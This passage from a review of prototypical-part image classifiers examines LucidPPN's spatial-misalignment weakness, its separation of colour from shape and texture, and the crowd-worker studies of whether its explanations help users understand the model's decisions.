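The display has another weakness, which concerns where the evidence comes from. A user who sees a pointer to a bird's head will assume that the score depends on the head. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, showed that this can be false. Their team included Rymarczyk, Tabor and Zieliński. They define spatial misalignment as the largest change in a part's similarity map that one can cause by altering only pixels outside the highlighted region:

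misalignment = max over altered images of ‖similarity map of the original − similarity map of the altered image‖

If the value is zero, nothing outside the region affects the match. Nobody can try every alteration, so Sacha and colleagues search for one that weakens the match. For each CUB test image, they take the prototypical part with the highest score and draw a box around the area where it responds most. They then change the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, each designed to lower the part's score.

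In ProtoPNet, the score fell by 24% on average and accuracy dropped from 76.4% to 68.2%, although the pixels in the box did not change. The score therefore also depends on pixels outside the box. The attack was deliberate, and an ordinary change of background would presumably do less harm.

*Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) reports that in most of the prototype models it reviewed, every cell of the final map depends on the entire photograph. This happens because each layer of a convolutional network combines a cell with its neighbors, so the area that influences a cell grows with every layer. ShapeTexNet has the same problem. One stage of its ConvNeXt-tiny backbone contains nine layers that each combine 7 by 7 cells. At eight pixels per cell, these layers alone extend the area to more than 400 pixels, and the photograph is 224 pixels wide.

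Background changes affect ColorNet much less. It processes each pixel of the shrunken photograph separately, so a change in the background can't alter the color score on the bird's head. Such a change can still affect which color score the user sees, because the model selects the location where the product of ColorNet's and ShapeTexNet's scores is highest. If the change lowers ShapeTexNet's score at the head, the model may select a different location.

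Pach and colleagues list spatial misalignment among the limitations that LucidPPN inherits, but they don't measure it. Sacha and colleagues tested four older models for it, but not PIP-Net. The closest available figures come from Janusz and colleagues, who ran the same attack on ProtoQuant with a ConvNeXt-tiny network. The part's score fell by 6.8% on average and accuracy by 1.7 points. ProtoQuant leaves that network unchanged while LucidPPN retrains it, so LucidPPN's result could be quite different.

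Sacha and colleagues reduced this problem by covering random rectangles of the training images with noise or gray. This alone cut ProtoPNet's loss of accuracy under attack from 8.2 points to 1.6, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly. LucidPPN's training has no such step, but one looks easy to add. Carmichael and colleagues use shallower networks or stop at earlier layers, so that each cell depends on a limited area. This gives a firmer guarantee but lowers accuracy. Their model reached 75.3% on CUB when a cell depended on about a tenth of the image, and 81.8% when it depended on all of it.

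### Separating shape from texture

Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on prototypical-parts models in *This looks like what?* (2025, revised 2026). Zieliński co-wrote the survey and also helped create LucidPPN, so their assessment of it is not fully independent. They credit LucidPPN with some semantic clarity about color but write that "other relevant features such as shape and texture remain overlooked". "Overlooked" is too harsh, because LucidPPN devotes its larger branch to these two features. It would be fairer to say that LucidPPN doesn't separate shape from texture.

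One of the two approaches Elhadri and colleagues suggest is to alter a feature of the input and check whether the prototypical part still responds, as Nauta and colleagues did in 2020. This works on a trained model without changing it, so one could keep the single-branch model and its 86.6% accuracy on birds. It can also test shape and texture separately. But it needs an extra run for each alteration, and the result is harder to interpret if the alteration also changes other features. LucidPPN's color score needs no such test because it is a factor in the prediction.

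The two approaches would combine well. One could smooth the texture in ShapeTexNet's gray image and measure how far the shape-and-texture score falls. Color could not confound the result, because ShapeTexNet receives no color.

Their other suggestion is to learn separate prototypical parts for color, shape and texture, which Pach and colleagues also name as a goal for their future work. This is harder than separating color from the other two, as LucidPPN does. A fixed formula can remove color pixel by pixel, but shape and texture are both patterns of light and dark that differ mainly in scale. The bars on a wing look like texture from a distance and like separate shapes close up. Any rule for dividing shape from texture will be partly arbitrary, and judging by the color split, it may also reduce accuracy.

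In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning*, Anilkumar Girija, Hoemann and colleagues (2026) take another approach to texture by training a prototype network to ignore it. They leave each training image clean or alter it with blur, speckle noise or random color changes. A side branch learns to recognize which of the four versions it has received, while the main network is trained to prevent this. The main network should then stop encoding the fine detail that reveals the alteration.

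The paper tests its network on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. An ordinary ResNet-50 chose the class of the texture 55.1% of the time, a prototype network without the side branch 62.8%, and the full network 29.7%. Accuracy on normal photographs fell from 99.1% to 98.2%.

The network from Anilkumar Girija and colleagues relies less on texture, but it doesn't help separate texture from shape, which LucidPPN leaves mixed. It has no texture score to show a user, and it treats color and texture as one nuisance because random color changes are among its stand-ins for texture. It also averages each prototype's similarity over the best-matching half of the image, so a match no longer identifies a particular patch. It's unclear whether the method would suit birds. The study used ten broad classes such as airplane, cat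 and chair, which a silhouette can usually distinguish, but streaks on the breast may be what distinguishes two sparrows with the same outline.

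## What users understood from the explanations

LucidPPN's separate scores justify the loss of accuracy only if they help people understand the model. Pach and colleagues tested this in two studies with crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. In the first study, workers tried to predict a model's decision from its explanation. In the second, they judged how much color had influenced LucidPPN's decision.

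### HIVE, the model for the first study

The first study imitates *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), a procedure for testing whether visual explanations are useful to people. Kim and colleagues applied it to four methods in 19 studies with 950 participants. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explain decisions with prototypical parts, which ProtoTree arranges in a decision tree. GradCAM and BagNet produce heatmaps that highlight the important regions of an image. Kim and colleagues hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than their knowledge of birds.

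In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. They found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. ProtoPNet did slightly better, but participants still believed 53.6% of its wrong predictions, compared with 73.2% of its correct ones.

In the main task, participants saw four predictions for one image, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. They did so about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They did much better when the model had classified the image correctly. With GradCAM on birds, they picked the correct species 71.2% of the time in those cases, but only 26.4% of the time when the model was wrong. ProtoPNet's figure of 54.5% comes only from images that it classified correctly.

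Kim and colleagues also asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. For low-risk uses such as bird identification, the average answer was 6.2 percentage points. An ordinary ConvNeXt-tiny is 6.9 points more accurate than LucidPPN on birds, so by this standard the average participant would narrowly prefer the ordinary network. The comparison is rough because the participants had seen other models' explanations, not LucidPPN's.

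### Predicting the model's decision

Pach and colleagues recruited 90 workers for their first study, 30 each for PIP-Net, LucidPPN and the single-branch model. Each worker received €1.50 for answering ten questions. Each question showed a CUB photograph and the prototypical parts of the model's two most probable species, without any scores. The worker completed the sentence "Based on the given evidence, the model would predict…" with one of the two species, so random guessing would give an expected accuracy of 50%.

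| Explanations from | Mean accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 60.0 | 18.1 |
| LucidPPN | 67.9 | 16.9 |
| Single-branch model | 69.9 | 12.8 |

All three groups did better than guessing. LucidPPN's lead over PIP-Net is less than one extra correct answer in ten. The p-value is 0.044, just below the usual limit of 0.05, so a lead at least this large would occur 4.4% of the time if the two kinds of explanation were equally helpful. The test was one-sided, which means it looked for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would give roughly 0.09.

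The single-branch model matters more here because its display resembles LucidPPN's but lacks the gray patches and the color bar. Workers who saw it scored 2 points higher than those who saw LucidPPN's, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.299). Pach and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy comes from part supervision, which makes two species easier to compare.

The study therefore provides no evidence that separating color helps people predict the model. It doesn't rule out a benefit either, since each group had only 30 workers. The reported averages and standard deviations are compatible with LucidPPN's display being anywhere from about 10 points worse to about 6 points better than the single-branch display.

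The first version of the paper, from May 2024, did not include this comparison. Pach and colleagues reported only 60 workers, split between PIP-Net and LucidPPN, with the same averages of 60.0% and 67.9%. A reader of that version could reasonably have credited the whole gain to the separation of color. The unchanged figures suggest that the single-branch group answered later. If so, differences between the recruits might also have affected the comparison. The abstract still presents LucidPPN's parts as less ambiguous and as "enhancing user understanding", even with the third group's results added.

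The choice of photographs also limits the result. Pach and colleagues used only images that all three models had classified correctly, so the model's decision was always the bird's true species. A worker could answer by picking the patches that looked more like the bird, without learning anything about how the model works. Explanations are most needed when a model is wrong, and HIVE suggests that people do worse in those cases. When Kim and colleagues asked participants which of four species a model explained with GradCAM had predicted, they answered correctly 69.2% of the time when the model was right and 53.6% when it was wrong.

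The PIP-Net group also saw fewer parts on average. PIP-Net uses a varying number of parts per species, so Pach and colleagues showed four, three, two or one in the proportion 5:3:2:1, which averages about three. LucidPPN's display always had four. This is a fair test of the two models as they are, but some of LucidPPN's lead may come from the extra part. Each model also supplied its own second species, so one group may have had easier alternatives than another.

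Nor did workers see explanations from the more accurate twelve-part LucidPPN, which would give a user three times as many rows to read.

### Hiding or showing the scores

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) criticize HIVE's design in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, and much of their criticism also applies to Pach and colleagues' studies. They object, for example, that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores, although the models' predictions depend on them. Workers in Pach and colleagues' first study never saw LucidPPN's pair of scores either, which is a serious omission because the pair is the main thing that sets its explanations apart.

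Davoodi and colleagues also object to sorting the prototypical parts by class, because many models compare an image with all their parts at once. This objection matters less for LucidPPN, which scores each species by its own parts.

Another objection is that the rectangle marking a match can include much of a bird even though the network responded mainly to the background beside it. PIP-Net and LucidPPN also display rectangular patches, so their displays carry the same risk. Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE covered only two prototype models on one dataset and relied on the assumption that a person can recognize what each part shows. Pach and colleagues likewise used only CUB and didn't check whether workers could recognize the parts.

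Davoodi and colleagues criticize HIVE's fine-grained ratings as unreliable because people may disagree about what each point on a scale means. The first LucidPPN study avoids this problem by offering two options, but the second uses a five-point scale.

In their own test, Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the ten prototypical parts that best matched an image, with a confidence score for each match and a number in place of the class name. Participants guessed the model's decision correctly 96.0% of the time for ProtoPNet and at least 85.4% of the time for three related models. For ProtoPool, they were correct only 48.8% of the time, apparently because a single part can count towards several classes.

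These figures look far better than HIVE's, but the task was easier. Davoodi and colleagues kept only images for which the ten parts alone led the model to the same decision. Participants could then often find the answer without looking at the pictures, by checking which class number appeared most often beside high confidence levels. Other participants, who judged the pictures, found the prototypical part and the matching region similar in 40.4% of cases for ProtoPNet and 43.0% for the best model. People can evidently predict a decision from scores even when most matches make little sense to them.

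### Judging the influence of color

The second LucidPPN study tests the separation of color more directly. Forty workers each answered ten questions, using a scale from 1 to 5 to answer "What is the influence of color on the model's decision?" All of them saw LucidPPN's gray patches and color bars, but only one group also saw the resemblance scores.

Workers without the scores were right 49.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Those with the scores were right 60.9% of the time. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016) and would remain so in a two-sided test (p ≈ 0.03). Pach and colleagues describe the second group as scoring "23% better", which is the relative improvement. The absolute gain is 11 percentage points.

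The gray patches and color bars were not enough for this task, and users needed the numbers as well. This is disappointing because Pach and colleagues designed the display to make the role of color visible. The result is still the best evidence that LucidPPN's separation can help a user, since neither PIP-Net nor the single-branch model has a separate color score.

How much the result means depends on what counted as a right answer. Pach and colleagues treated color as important if LucidPPN classified the photograph correctly and ShapeTexNet alone got it wrong, and as unimportant if both were right. They chose photographs so that nearly half fell into each group. This is a sensible way to define whether color changed the outcome, but it depends on every part of every species, while workers saw only one randomly chosen part, to keep them focused on color.

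The scores of the correct species alone don't show whether color was needed. Suppose every part of the correct species scores 0.8 for shape and texture and 1.0 for color, while every part of a rival scores 0.9 for shape and texture and 0.3 for color. ShapeTexNet alone would predict the rival, by 0.9 to 0.8. The full model predicts the correct species, by 0.80 to 0.27, so color changed the prediction. If the rival scored only 0.2 for shape and texture, color would not be needed, but the scores of the correct species would be the same.

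A worker can tell these cases apart only by seeing the rival species' scores. Pach and colleagues write that the questions included parts from one other species, but they don't specify how they picked it. Those parts would help if that species was the one ShapeTexNet had chosen by mistake. Even then, the two species might hardly differ on a randomly chosen part. Some workers may therefore have answered wrongly because they lacked information, not because they misunderstood the scores.

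The definition can also penalize a reasonable answer. If a cardinal's crest and its red plumage each point clearly to the right species, color counts as unimportant because ShapeTexNet would have succeeded without it. A worker who sees a color score of 1.0 for the cardinal and 0.1 for the other species might well rate color's influence as high, and in one sense would be right, because color did widen the gap between their scores.

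Pach and colleagues don't explain how they converted the ratings into accuracy. The obvious rule would count 4 and 5 as "important" and 1 and 2 as "unimportant", but a 3 is neither. They can't have marked all ten of each worker's answers right or wrong, because no division of 40 workers into two groups would then produce averages of both 49.50% and 60.87%. Perhaps they left out the 3s or gave partial credit. If they left them out, the accuracy covers only the questions on which workers chose a rating other than 3, and seeing the scores may have changed how often workers chose 3.

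The study also lacks a group that saw a different kind of color score. Nauta and colleagues' hue-shifting test would have supplied such a score for the single-branch model. Without that comparison, it's unclear whether users benefit from a model that processes color separately, or whether any reasonable measure of color's importance would have helped them as much.

### Letting users split a prototypical part

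Zieliński and Rymarczyk, who co-wrote LucidPPN, later worked with Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) on YoursProtoP, which lets users correct prototypical parts that they find confusing. In *Personalized Interpretability*, they acknowledge LucidPPN's attempt to break parts down into simpler features, but write that "the mixing of multiple features can still occur". They also object that LucidPPN, like other prototype models, gives users no way to correct a part.

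YoursProtoP addresses what Michalski and colleagues call inconsistent parts, whose best-matching patches fall into at least two groups that show different things, such as heads and wings. Prototype ambiguity is a different problem, because it can remain even when all the patches show the same kind of head.

YoursProtoP starts from a trained PIP-Net. To find suspicious parts, a program checks whether the network's internal descriptions of each part's patches form separate clusters. The user then sorts the patches of a suspicious part into "Concept A", "Concept B" or "Something Else". YoursProtoP copies the part, including its class weights, and trains one copy to respond to A and the other to B. Both copies also learn to respond weakly to patches that belong to other parts. The rest of the network stays fixed during this step, and a short final round of training adjusts the two copies' class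 weights.

For the user study, Michalski and colleagues recruited 54 people, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. Each group saw the ten parts that the program had rated most inconsistent for its dataset.

| Result (%) | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts that users judged inconsistent | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| Split parts that users judged more consistent | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Agreement between users on how to sort patches | 89 | 87 | 50 |

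The work took six to ten minutes on average. When the program sorted the bird patches by itself, the share of patches showing a part's most common body part rose from 84% to 90%, and the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3%. More extensive splitting may reduce accuracy, which fell as the number of splits grew in a test on computer-generated birds.

The high percentages in the first row apply only to PIP-Net's worst parts, which the program had picked out. The second row records the opinions of people who had just sorted the patches themselves and might expect an improvement. Michalski and colleagues didn't compare against a random split or test whether users could predict the model's decisions better afterwards. The low agreement on pets may mean that some parts mixed more than two concepts, which the method can't separate in one step.

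Splitting a part in two does little to resolve the ambiguity that LucidPPN targets. If all ten patches show a male cardinal's head, the user has no basis for dividing them into two groups. If some show red males and others brown females, the user could create one part for each, but still wouldn't know whether the new "red head" part depends on the red color or the crest.

LucidPPN could still benefit from such corrections, because one part can still cover both heads and wings, although part supervision makes this less likely. But adding YoursProtoP would require changes to both methods. LucidPPN uses sigmoids instead of PIP-Net's softmax, so the two copies' values are independent, and training would have to push the copies apart explicitly. LucidPPN also averages a fixed number of parts per species. A photograph of a male cardinal would match only the male copy, and the unmatched female copy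 would lower the score for the correct species.
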